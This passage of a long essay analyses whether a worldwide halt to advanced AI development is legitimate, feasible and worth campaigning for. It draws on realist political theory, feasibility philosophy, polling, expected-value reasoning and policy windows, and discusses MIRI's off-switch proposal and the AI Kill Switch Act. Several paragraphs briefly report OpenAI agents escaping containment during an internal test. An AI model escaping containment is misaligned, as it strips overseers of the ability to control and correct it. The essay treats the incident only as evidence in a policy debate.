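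Most campaigners appeal to the survival of people already alive rather than to this argument, so the charge weakens their case less. Disagreement alone does not count against a halt, because every law imposes one answer on people who prefer another. Jubb explains that realists accept this, and object to goals that make sense only if almost everybody already agrees. A two-year pause could survive a change of government and the hostility of a large minority, unlike a million-year pause, a length that Barnett says the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested.

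Disagreement also affects how campaigners should treat their opponents. Williams observes that losing a political decision does not mean having been wrong. He thinks it can be more respectful to treat people as opponents than as people who have made a mistake in an argument. On this view, campaigners for a halt should expect many well-informed people to keep opposing it, and should think about what those people would lose and what might make the loss bearable. Williams also considers it ordinary political work to find proposals and images that narrow differences, or sometimes sharpen them.

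### Could a body that enforced a halt be legitimate?

Barnett thinks a halt is possible. In 2023, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than a decade and had no fixed end date. He points out that temporary bans can last, as when Germany suspended nuclear power for three months in 2011 and then phased it out. But he worries about what governments would have to do to keep a halt in place.

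He compares AI to tax havens. Governments broadly agree that they would benefit from a high minimum tax on capital, yet some countries keep taxes low because they profit from it. Breaking a ban on AI could be far more profitable, and it would become cheaper over time. Barnett estimates that people may eventually be able to train a human-level system with about 10^24 calculations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, hardware progress would cancel the increase after about three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years. Better training methods would shorten this further. One estimate for computer vision is that the computation needed for a given performance halved every nine months. If both trends continued, the ban's effect on cost would be gone in about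 two years.

A strict ban would slow these trends, but Barnett thinks it would require even more intrusive enforcement. Researchers can improve training methods with small experiments and share them online, so stopping them would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need "a global police state", and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. He admits that this depends on hard questions about how well countries can cooperate. Governments have kept up bans on human cloning without such measures, although cloning offers them far less wealth than AI.

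Barnett mostly weighs costs and benefits. Williams's demand also concerns what the enforcers could say to the people they coerce. If inspectors forbid a programmer to publish an algorithm, although her country never signed the treaty, and insist that she would be wrong to resist, they are claiming authority over her and owe her a justification that she could recognise as one. Telling her that their governments are stronger than hers would not be enough. Her agreement would not be enough either if the inspectors had controlled everything she read on the subject.

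The enforcers would not have to meet an impossibly high standard, because Williams treats legitimacy as a threshold that real governments can reach. Hall contrasts him with A. John Simmons, a philosopher who thinks that a state is legitimate only if its subjects actually consented to it, and that no existing state is therefore legitimate. For Williams, what meets the threshold differs between societies, though he tended to say that in the modern world only liberal states could meet it. Jubb disagrees, because authoritarian governments such as China's often seem to meet the expectations of the people they rule. American and Chinese citizens might therefore need different reasons to accept the same limits on AI. National regulators who enforce a shared treaty could give each public reasons it already recognises, while a world government would have to find reasons that worked everywhere. This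 favours a halt that relies on existing states and a small number of supervised data centres, while advanced AI still needs such centres.

### A realist case for drastic measures

Realists who put security first may be more willing than moralists to support a halt. If AI might kill everyone, preventing that is part of the first political question, and most other political goals depend on the answer. Galston calls the safety of the people "a permanent polestar of political judgment". He also reports that many realists think leaders facing serious disorder may have to use means that would be wrong in normal times. In Williams's account, a state's inability to protect a badly exposed group of subjects is itself an objection to the state. Campaigners can extend this objection to a government that lets companies put its whole population in grave danger.

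Galston adds that an appeal to public safety does not justify everything, and rulers have often invented emergencies to gain power. Security can also be a reason to race, since an official who fears a rival's AI more than losing control of AI will want to build faster. Realist principles do not settle which fear is better founded.

Barnett accepts part of this argument. He agrees that a worldwide AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and he would choose the police state if catastrophe were clearly imminent. But in 2023 he thought the case for catastrophe was too abstract and lacked firm evidence about how real systems behave. Some such evidence now exists, including the OpenAI agents' escape from containment. That escape weakens Barnett's main reason for doubt, though a single escape that people survived does not show that catastrophe is imminent.

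### Realism as an excuse

"Be realistic" can mean "accept whoever is in charge". Chin (2017), in *Challenging Political Theory*, criticises the usual realist reading of Williams for focusing only on stability. Someone who valued only stability would have little reason to object to an AI company that had become too important for a government to confront. A company can also benefit when people believe nobody can stop AI, whether or not this is true.

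Realists can apply Williams's test for manufactured consent, under which people's acceptance of a risk does not justify it if those who profit from it have convinced them that resistance is pointless. Jubb distinguishes sober realists, who emphasise the goods that political order makes possible, from radical realists, who find the existing order unacceptable. Both ask how power works, but they can reach opposite conclusions about whether to defend the existing order. Williams also noted that a minority opinion can become mainstream even in the very short term, so realists have no reason to treat today's list of credible policies as fixed.

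Realists want campaigners to give an account of power and legitimacy, and they can ask for this however likely the campaign is to succeed. Even if a halt to AI development had a one-in-fifty chance of becoming law, its supporters could say who would inspect the data centres, what the inspectors would tell the people they stopped, how the public could remove them, and what the campaign would do if the government heard the warning and decided to race. A bill to put all advanced AI under the army's control, without outside oversight, might pass easily, but its supporters would have no good answer to most of these questions.

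## When is a demand infeasible, and can campaigning change that?

A halt to AI development might have a one-in-fifty chance of becoming law either because governments lack the means to enforce it or because they lack the will. Campaigners can do little about the first obstacle, but campaigns exist to change legislators' minds. Philosophers have tried to distinguish the two obstacles.

### Hard and soft limits

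Gilabert and Lawford-Smith argue in *Political Feasibility* that, roughly, a state of affairs is feasible if people could actually bring it about. They divide obstacles into hard constraints, which rule an outcome out, and soft constraints, which only make it less likely. Logic is the plainest hard constraint. For example, no government can give every citizen more than the average income. Lawford-Smith (2012) points out in *Understanding Political Feasibility* that some hard constraints are temporary. A builder cannot spend more than he could possibly raise this year, but next year he may be able to raise more. The main soft constraints are economic, institutional and cultural. For example, a capitalist economy makes socialist reforms less likely to succeed, but reformers can weaken such constraints over time.

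Few serious proposals break a hard constraint, so a test with only two answers, feasible or infeasible, rules out very little. Lawford-Smith prefers to measure feasibility in degrees:

feasibility of an outcome = probability of the outcome, given the best action open to the agent

Under this formula, feasibility depends on who is acting. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans emigrate, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because Australia depends on Kim's decision. Similarly, a national ban on superintelligence is quite feasible for Congress, whose members could vote for it, but much less feasible for a campaign group that has to persuade them. A worldwide halt is less feasible still for one country acting alone. Someone who calls a halt infeasible should therefore say who would be trying to achieve it.

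### "They won't" and "they can't"

The philosopher David Estlund observed that he could dance like a chicken in front of his boss, although he almost certainly never will. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, uses cases like this to show that an unlikely action can still be feasible. Australia, for example, could invade Tuvalu, though it almost certainly won't. A prediction that people won't do something is also a poor excuse for them, because otherwise they could escape any obligation by being determined to ignore it.

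On Southwood and Geoffrey Brennan's account, something is feasible for a group if the group would be reasonably likely to succeed at it by trying. Australia could settle refugees on its own territory instead of offshore, since the main obstacle is that its government doesn't want to. But Australia could not eradicate recreational drugs however hard it tried.

The forecast for a demand may be low only because few people are trying to achieve it. Suppose that a ban on superintelligence has a 2% chance of passing Congress next year. There might be a 4% chance that congressional leaders will make a serious attempt and a 50% chance that an attempt would succeed (0.04 × 0.50 = 0.02). A campaign that raised the chance of a serious attempt to 40% would then raise the chance of a ban to 20%. But if the leaders were already certain to try and had only a 2% chance of succeeding, persuading them to try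 would achieve nothing.

Critics think this account makes too many things feasible. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he cannot bring himself to enter the water, even to save someone. He would succeed if he tried, but he cannot try. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* makes a related objection, that the account misses the obstacles that stop people from trying. A senator who might lose office by defying the party's leader faces a real obstacle, but voters and donors can change it, unlike a phobia.

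Southwood notes that even if every member of a group could do their part, that doesn't settle whether they could work together. In Lawford-Smith's example, a vineyard's grapes are about to spoil. A fruit-pickers' union could save them, but the same number of strangers could not, because each is unwilling to start alone.

### How small changes can move a crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on who starts. In his model, each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must be acting before that person joins. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, and the person with threshold 1 then joins. That is enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 are acting.

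If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to act. A poll would find almost identical opinions in the two crowds, even though only the original one produces a mass movement.

The example also shows how beliefs about feasibility can be self-fulfilling. Suppose everyone in the original crowd thinks one fewer person is acting than really is. The person with threshold 1 then thinks nobody is acting and stays at home, and so does everyone with a higher threshold. If a campaigner brings the second crowd one outsider who will act whatever happens, two people are acting, and the whole crowd eventually joins. In either crowd, most people would have been right to predict failure as long as nobody did anything unusual.

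Real people don't have fixed thresholds, and they can watch only a small part of a crowd. But the economist Timur Kuran used a similar model in 1991 to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including dissidents and foreign experts. People who hated their governments had pretended to support them because opposition was dangerous, so each person knew their own opinion but saw only other people's pretence. When a few protests went unpunished, some people with low thresholds showed what they thought, which made it safer for others. In Leipzig, weekly marches grew to about 70,000 people by 9 October, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. About three-quarters of East Germans polled the following year said the events had taken them completely by surprise.

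Kuran's theory explains why nobody could foresee the revolutions, so campaigners cannot use it to predict that their own cause is about to take off. Small protests usually stay small, and in June 1989 the Chinese government ended a very large one by force. Americans also risk little by telling a pollster that they dislike AI, so Kuran's account fits them less well than it fits some insiders, such as the people Leahy and Gabe met who would welcome a halt but publicly ask only for what seems feasible. If enough of these insiders are waiting for one another to speak up, legislators will hear milder views from experts than the experts hold.

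### Do people misjudge what others support?

The best evidence that people underestimate public support for policies comes from research on climate policy. For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 US adults in spring 2021. They asked participants what percentage of Americans supported each of four policies, and what percentage were at least somewhat worried about climate change. They then compared the guesses with national polls that the same survey company had run that year for researchers at Yale. The survey and the polls described the policies identically, so a flattering description should have raised the guesses as well as the measured support.

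| Opinion | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies, offset by other tax cuts | 67% | 37% |
| All electricity from renewables by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |

Between 79% and 88% of participants guessed too low on each item, and the average guess was at least 20 points too low in every state. Both Democrats and Republicans underestimated support, but Republicans did so by more. Sparkman and colleagues also cite earlier research in which many congressional staffers underestimated their districts' support for limits on carbon pollution, which could affect legislation more directly than the public's error.

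They suggest that the mistake could be self-fulfilling, because people who feel outnumbered talk less about an issue and tend to conform. In an article from Princeton University (2022), Sparkman described the reasoning as "I support this but I think other people don't", which leads people to conclude that nothing more can be done. But the survey measured the misperception without testing whether it made anyone less willing to act.

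Later research confirms the gap but casts doubt on that last step. A survey in several countries, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*, found that people in every country underestimated how common belief in human-caused climate change is, by between 7.5 points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, reports on five surveys by Kevin Tiede and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the US. Participants underestimated large shares and overestimated small ones, as people tend to do when they guess proportions of any kind. This tendency may explain part of the gap in the American study, but probably not all of it, because it should pull guesses about a 66% share towards 50%, not down to 38%.

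In one survey by Tiede's team, 37% of people said they would give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but 4% did so when they had the chance. Telling other participants that 68% of people were willing to give made them more willing to say they would too, but had no obvious effect on donations. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change* describes a similar result in German data. Correcting people's beliefs about others is therefore, on its own, a weak way to get them to act. In Granovetter's model, people respond to others who are visibly acting, which may be why a poll result moves them less than a crowd would.

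### PauseAI's case that a pause is feasible

PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that pessimism about strong regulation can only act as a self-fulfilling prophecy. It supports this with two kinds of claim, which concern different parts of the forecast.

According to the page, polls put support for a pause at almost 70% and support for a treaty banning human-level AI at over 60%. If those numbers are right, voters are not the main obstacle, and politicians who think a pause would be unpopular are mistaken. The polls measure willingness, not whether a pause would work.

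The page's claims about computer chips describe what would happen if governments tried to control them. It suggests tracking the chips that train large models the way governments track nuclear materials. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and only TSMC, in Taiwan, can manufacture them. The page also says that only Nvidia designs the most advanced AI processors, which is an overstatement because Google designs its own. Still, there are so few suppliers that a handful of governments would have real control over new chips.

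That is good evidence that a halt is not impossible, but it doesn't show that enforcement would work. Inspectors would also have to find the chips already sold and, because the same chips can run ordinary commercial services, learn what each data centre was computing. If training methods keep improving, as Barnett expects, smaller and smaller groups of chips would become dangerous.

PauseAI is also too optimistic about politics in places, such as in its claim that the public is not politically divided on AI. Most members of both parties want caution, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

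### What Americans say about a pause or a ban

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, found that 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what US companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated and 47% chose to slow down. A CBS News poll in the same month also found that Americans want to slow AI, not stop it.

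*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, found that support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. Asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose standards and 21% the ban. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. These answers are consistent, since most of these voters want safeguards and will accept a ban if they can't have anything milder. PauseAI can therefore fairly describe a pause as acceptable to most Americans, but not as what most of them would choose.

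Poll results also change when the question names what would be banned. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Someone can hold that view and still want today's models to improve.

These polls have other limits. Respondents give up nothing by expressing support, and the gap between pledges and donations in Tiede's surveys suggests how far support can shrink when people have to pay. None of the questions covered whether people would accept more expensive services or slower medical research in exchange for a pause, or how much the issue would affect their vote. The polls also covered only Americans, while a worldwide halt would need the agreement of other governments, some of which are barely accountable to their publics.

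Disbelief may matter for an AI pause too. The same survey that found support for an immediate pause also found, according to the Future of Life Institute, that a majority expected companies to develop superhuman AI anyway. These respondents may underestimate how many people support a pause, or they may know the polls and doubt that politicians will listen. Researchers could find out by using Sparkman and colleagues' study design to ask about an AI pause.

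### When changing beliefs is not enough

Voters seem less worried about China than President Trump is. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) of the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that Trump has resisted slowing down because China might gain an advantage, although 64% of Americans in their poll thought AI was moving too fast.

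Whether campaigners can remove that obstacle by changing beliefs depends on what each government wants. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to halt or race, and each rates the outcome 4 if both halt, 3 if it races while the other halts, 2 if both race, and 1 if it halts while the other races. If a government thinks the other will halt with probability *p*, halting is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Halting is better whenever *p* is above one half. Both governments would like a halt, and each may race only because it expects the other to. In this case pessimism is self-fulfilling, and credible assurances could end the race.

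If racing while the other side halts is worth 5 instead of 3, because a lead in AI would be so valuable, then racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always one more than halting. Each government will race even if it is certain that the other will stop, so trust alone cannot produce a halt. Something has to change the values, such as inspections that would expose a cheat before it gained much, or evidence that a government could not control the system it had raced to build. Campaigners can help to supply that evidence, but their beliefs do not affect whether a government could control the system.

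PauseAI's page avoids much of this difficulty by suggesting that a ban in the US, or even just California, would pause the most advanced work, since China seems far behind. That assumption no longer holds, because the best Chinese models are now only months behind. PauseAI also expects a government that recognises the danger to want to stop other countries too, but Landau-Taylor warned that it might instead decide to build the most advanced AI first.

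## When is a campaign with a small chance of success worth its cost?

A campaign group can rarely make a worldwide halt likely, but it may be able to make one slightly more likely. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how much good a halt would do, what the campaign costs and what harm it might cause along the way. Decision theorists combine such quantities by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products, which gives an expected value. A simple version for campaigns is:

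value = (change in the chance of winning the demand × benefit) − cost − (change in the chance of a bad side effect × its harm)

Suppose a campaign costs 1 unit and its demand would bring a benefit of 1,000 units. The campaign raises the chance of winning by half a percentage point, which is worth 0.005 × 1,000, or 5. It also makes a public backlash against all AI regulation 2 points more likely. The backlash would do 100 units of harm, so this subtracts 2. The campaign is worth 5 − 1 − 2, or +2. If it made the backlash 5 points more likely, it would be worth 5 − 1 − 5, or −1, and the group should not run it. (For evidence on real backlashes, see *Can demanding too much set back smaller gains?*)

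A campaign's value depends on how much it raises the chance of success, not on the total chance. Raising a bill's chance from 1% to 1.5% is worth as much as raising it from 60% to 60.5%. A campaign for a bill that is certain to pass wastes money, just like a campaign for one that is certain to fail. The Associated Press judged the Sanders ban bill unlikely to pass, but that estimate of its total chance doesn't settle whether introducing it was worth the effort.

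### When the total odds still matter

Very low odds do limit how much a campaign can achieve. If a halt has only a 0.05% chance even with the campaign, the campaign has added at most 0.05 percentage points. In the example, that is worth 0.5, less than the cost of 1. The lowest total chance that could justify the campaign is its cost divided by the benefit, here 0.1%, before any allowance for backlash. A one-in-fifty chance is 20 times this minimum. The minimum resembles the one that some just war theorists require, except that it falls as the stakes rise.

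The total chance of success is also easier to estimate than how much a campaign changes it. Forecasters can bet on whether Congress will pass a bill by a given date and then find out who was right, but nobody can rerun the year without the campaign. People who believe in their work probably overestimate its effect, and small errors matter. If the true gain in the example is 0.1 points, not 0.5, the campaign is worth 1 − 1 − 2, or −2. Campaigners can look for smaller signs of influence, such as a legislator who endorses a bill after a meeting or an agency that asks for draft text. These signs show that someone is listening, but not how much the campaign has changed the chance of success.

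Even a campaign with a positive value may not be the best use of the money. Suppose a licensing law would bring only a tenth of the halt's benefit, or 100 units, but the same group could raise the law's chance of passing by 5 points without risking a backlash. That campaign would be worth 5 − 1, or 4, twice as much as the campaign for a halt. But if a dozen groups already lobby for licensing, one more might add only 2 points, and its campaign would be worth 1, half as much as the campaign for a halt. A less popular demand can therefore be the better investment because few people are working on it.

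### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

If the benefit in the formula is large enough, even a tiny increase in the chance of achieving it will outweigh the cost. Someone who puts an enormous value on human survival could therefore use the formula to justify giving up almost anything for almost no chance of success. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any modest good that is certain and any probability above zero, there is some larger good for which that probability is better than the certain good.

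Wilkinson illustrates this with a choice between two charities. A donation of $2,000 to the first will buy bed nets that are certain to save one person from malaria. The second studies how to run human minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future. It will almost certainly fail, but there is a tiny chance that the donation will lead to infinitely many happy lives. Someone who maximises expected value must give to the second charity, even if that chance is one in 10^100. This conclusion goes against Wilkinson's own intuition, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

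One of Wilkinson's arguments, taken from Nicholas Beckstead, proceeds by small steps. A 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion people seems better than saving one person for certain. A very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people seems better still, and so on. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone has fallen to one in a million. If every step was an improvement, this last gamble is better than the certain rescue. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some point no number of extra lives can make up for a tiny drop in probability. Wilkinson admits that some people will readily accept that.

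One way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that extra lives add less and less value as the total grows. But then which charity a donor should choose today may depend on how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. Wilkinson also argues that every way of rejecting fanaticism runs into some version of this problem, and he defends the argument against two recent critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

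The simplest alternative is to ignore very small chances. The eighteenth-century French naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything less likely than one in 10,000 as impossible. Nicholas Smith argues that some cutoff like this is unavoidable, since people cannot calculate with perfect precision and any workable rule must tolerate small errors. Wilkinson replies that the same reasoning would let people double the cutoff, then triple it, until they could ignore everything.

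Bradley Monton gives a more personal reason against pursuing tiny chances. Maximising expected value works well over a very long run of gambles, but people live once and make few large decisions. Someone who devotes a career to a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly achieve nothing. Wilkinson answers that morality is about how the whole world goes, and that if enough people take good long shots, some will succeed. This answer fits political campaigns badly because it relies on many separate gambles, whereas thousands of people who support the same treaty are all betting on one event.

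According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney thinks critics of fanaticism should prefer a middle position called "permissivism", on which neither the long shot nor the sure thing has to be the better choice. This seems the most reasonable view for people spending their own time and money. It would be harder to accept from a government that gave up guaranteed benefits for its citizens in return for a tiny chance of something better.

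### Are the odds of AI campaigns that small?

Most AI campaigns can be justified without fanaticism. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a worldwide halt by half a percentage point, and a halt would lower the chance of human extinction by 10 percentage points. The chance that the campaign saves humanity is then 0.005 × 0.10, or one in 2,000. With eight billion people alive, the campaign would save four million lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

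A sceptic might think that the campaign adds only 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a halt, and that a halt would lower the risk of catastrophe by one point. The chance that the campaign prevents a catastrophe is then one in 200,000, which is below Buffon's line, and the expected number of lives saved is 40,000. Even so, people take risks of this size seriously elsewhere. For example, regulators would investigate a vaccine that killed one recipient in 200,000.

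People also tend to dismiss chances much larger than these. Wilkinson cites a study in which many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. Someone who dismisses a treaty with a one-in-fifty chance of success as hopeless may be making the same mistake.

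If 10,000 people contribute equally to a campaign with a one-in-2,000 chance of saving humanity, each adds one chance in 20 million. If they all treated that as zero, none would take part, and the campaign's one-in-2,000 chance would be lost. Any cut-off for small chances should therefore apply to the campaign as a whole.

The worry about fanaticism is stronger when campaigners use the size of the stakes to avoid asking whether their campaign helps. A campaign that can raise the chance of human survival can probably also lower it. Landau-Taylor, for example, predicts that a government alarmed about AI would race to build it. Suppose a campaign makes a halt worth 1,000 units half a percentage point more likely, and also makes a race that would do 1,000 units of harm half a percentage point more likely. The two effects cancel, leaving only the campaign's cost. They would still cancel if the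 stakes were a million times larger, because the benefit and the harm would grow equally.

### Pausing in order to learn

A decision can be valuable because it leaves other decisions open. Economists worked out the basic argument in two separate 1974 papers, one by Claude Henry and the other, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher. Both papers dealt with projects that destroy something nobody can restore, such as a wilderness. The OECD calls this kind of value "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

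Suppose a government can gain 20 units by damming a valley. Left in its natural state, the valley is equally likely to be worth 0 or 30, an average of 15, so if the government has to decide now, it should build the dam. But suppose a year's research would show what the valley is worth. The government could then keep the valley if it is worth 30 and build the dam if it is worth nothing, for an average of 25. The chance to learn is therefore worth 5 units, and the government should wait unless a year's delay would lose more than that.

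The argument holds only if people are uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and they can learn something useful before they decide. Supporters of a pause can argue that superintelligence meets all three conditions, because nobody knows whether its makers could control it, a mistake might be permanent, and safety research might provide an answer.

The most doubtful condition is that people would learn during the delay. If critics are right that a pause would confine researchers to weaker models that teach them little, delay would do some harm and have almost no option value. Waiting can also cause permanent losses, since patients may die before new medicines reach them and a country that gives up its lead in AI may never regain it. The argument favours the choice that keeps more possibilities open, and people who fear a rival's AI more than a loss of control may think this means building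 sooner.

### Keeping a pause available

A campaign can also preserve the option to pause, which is valuable even to someone who does not want a pause yet. An official might think that pausing today would be a mistake but want the government to be able to pause next year if a model does something frightening.

Suppose that preparing a law costs 1 unit, and that the law would be worth 100 if it passed. It can pass only in a crisis, which has a 20% chance of happening. In a crisis, the law has a 30% chance of passing if someone has prepared it and a 10% chance if nobody has. Preparation therefore adds 0.20 × (0.30 − 0.10) × 100 = 4 units of expected value, or 3 after subtracting the cost.

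Preparation raises the law's overall chance of passing only from 2% to 6%, so a journalist who predicted it would fail would probably be right. Preparing is still reasonable, because it costs so little compared with what the law would be worth.

### Policy windows

The example assumes that some laws can pass only at unusual moments. The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard version of this idea in 1984. He described three "streams" that usually run separately: the problems officials are worried about, the solutions specialists have developed, and the political mood. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join all three. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) compares a policy window to a space launch, which controllers abort unless every condition is right.

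Officials' attention can shift to a problem overnight, but a workable solution may take years or decades to develop. Cairney, quoting Kingdon, writes that once the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". People who want change therefore develop a proposal first and wait for a problem it could solve. In *The opening of a policy window*, Crossley (2022) quotes a policy analyst, interviewed by Kingdon, who compared advocates to surfers who have to be ready to paddle when the big wave comes.

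Kingdon's account favours only some bold demands, because a proposal is ready only if it could work and enough people in the field already find it acceptable. He called the slow process of getting them used to an idea "softening up". Five years of marches for a halt could help with this, but officials would still have nothing to adopt if nobody had worked out who would inspect which data centres. A finished treaty text is also unlikely to pass in a crisis if no diplomat has ever taken it seriously.

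Researchers often use Kingdon's terms loosely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, quote a 2016 review which found that scholars share his vocabulary but not always his definitions. It is also much easier to recognise a window after a law has passed than to predict one, so the 20% in the example could only be a guess. (For windows that opened, see *What became of arms-control campaigns that were thought hopeless?* and the climate campaigns after it.)

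Events in 2026 show how a political opportunity for regulation can open only partly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and members of Congress introduced a bill on AI shutdowns two days later. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for more government oversight. But *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Sloan and Jalonick, 2026) reported that President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", and that the House Speaker largely deferred to him. Two weeks later, the Speaker was promising "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

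In Kingdon's terms, officials had a problem and several proposals, but the politics was missing. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, explained it more simply: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The breach was apparently not frightening enough to prompt action. A change of government can also open a policy window, so the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections may improve the prospects of the 2026 bills.

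### The off-switch

Some campaigners for a halt have made keeping a pause available a second demand. In 2024 MIRI said that its goal was a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, but that it also had "a less dramatic request". It wanted governments and AI companies to install an "off-switch" so that they could shut everything down if they later decided to. The off-switch would consist of international controls on computing power strong enough to halt dangerous development, and procedures for using them quickly.

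The off-switch is separate from the halt. In a later research agenda, MIRI's Technical Governance Team accepts that people may not agree that a halt is necessary, but thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop. The team adds that the same monitoring would help governments to deal with terrorism and international instability, so people who doubt that AI will escape control have reasons to want it too. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe technical measures that governments could put in place beforehand. (Peter Barnett, the lead author, is not the Barnett who warned that a long pause might require a global police state.)

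The closest thing in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced after the breach. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability if a system might cause catastrophic harm. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

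According to The Next Web, the bill's sponsors cite polling in which 86% of the public support a compulsory off-switch. That is far more than the share who choose a ban when polls also offer safety standards. Four months after its introduction, however, the bill was still in committee, and Lieu was trying to get it passed before the end of the session.

The bill would secure only a small part of what MIRI wants. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that companies offer to other people, and it sets a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. A company could therefore keep training a more dangerous model in private. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which the bill's sponsors cite, began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

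Calling the off-switch "uncontroversial" also understates what the international version would require. Governments would have to let outsiders monitor their data centres before they had agreed to stop anything, and they might suspect that the monitoring was a way to spy on them. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* warns that the power to switch off models becomes a political or commercial weapon if it is too concentrated, and that nobody can use it in time if it is too widely shared. These drawbacks do not make the off-switch a bad idea, but they should be counted along with the cost of drafting the law.

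### When preparation fails to pay

A window may never open, and in the example preparation is worth its cost only if the chance of a crisis is at least 5%. At 3%, it is worth 0.6 and costs 1. With AI, the event that alarms everyone might also be the catastrophe itself. If half of the possible crises would come too late for any law to help, a 20% chance of a crisis gives only a 10% chance of a useful window, and preparation is worth 2 instead of 4. So if people expect AI to become dangerous suddenly, they have less reason to prepare for a later window and more reason to press for a halt now.

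Readiness can also decay as staff leave, sponsors lose their seats and technical details go out of date. If training gets cheaper, for instance, the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold will miss more and more dangerous systems. People may also have spread copies of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, beyond any government's reach by the time an order is issued. TechRound calls a legal switch without technical infrastructure "a declaration rather than a control". Suppose preparation adds 20 percentage points to the law's chance of success at first, and this advantage halves every year. If the crisis comes after two years, the advantage is 5 points, and the preparation is worth 0.20 × 0.05 × 100, or 1, which only covers its cost. Campaigners can slow the decay by updating their drafts, but then they have to pay for preparation every year.

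A small success can also close a policy window. According to the Commons Library's summary of Kingdon, windows can close when a problem seems to have been fixed. After a frightening incident, Congress might mistake a weak shutdown law for a solution. MIRI fears something similar, and expects most safety legislation to end up as ineffective compromises. But Bullock's case for the Great American AI Act applies here too, because even a weak law can build expertise that a stronger one would need. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the weak law gives officials real work to do.

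Finally, a campaign can use up goodwill that it will need later. If a group spends years accusing legislators of gambling with everyone's lives, those legislators may not take its calls when the crisis comes. In the example, if this lowered the prepared law's chance from 30% to 12%, the whole effort would be worth 0.4, less than it cost. But a group also can't work entirely quietly, because softening up an idea takes publicity and legislators won't call a group they have never heard of. This is true even though the people Kingdon studied "lie in wait" with their solutions, as Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes him. MIRI's blunt approach can succeed only if the people who stopped inviting it, or their successors, are willing to listen when a window opens.

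## What became of arms-control campaigns that were thought hopeless?

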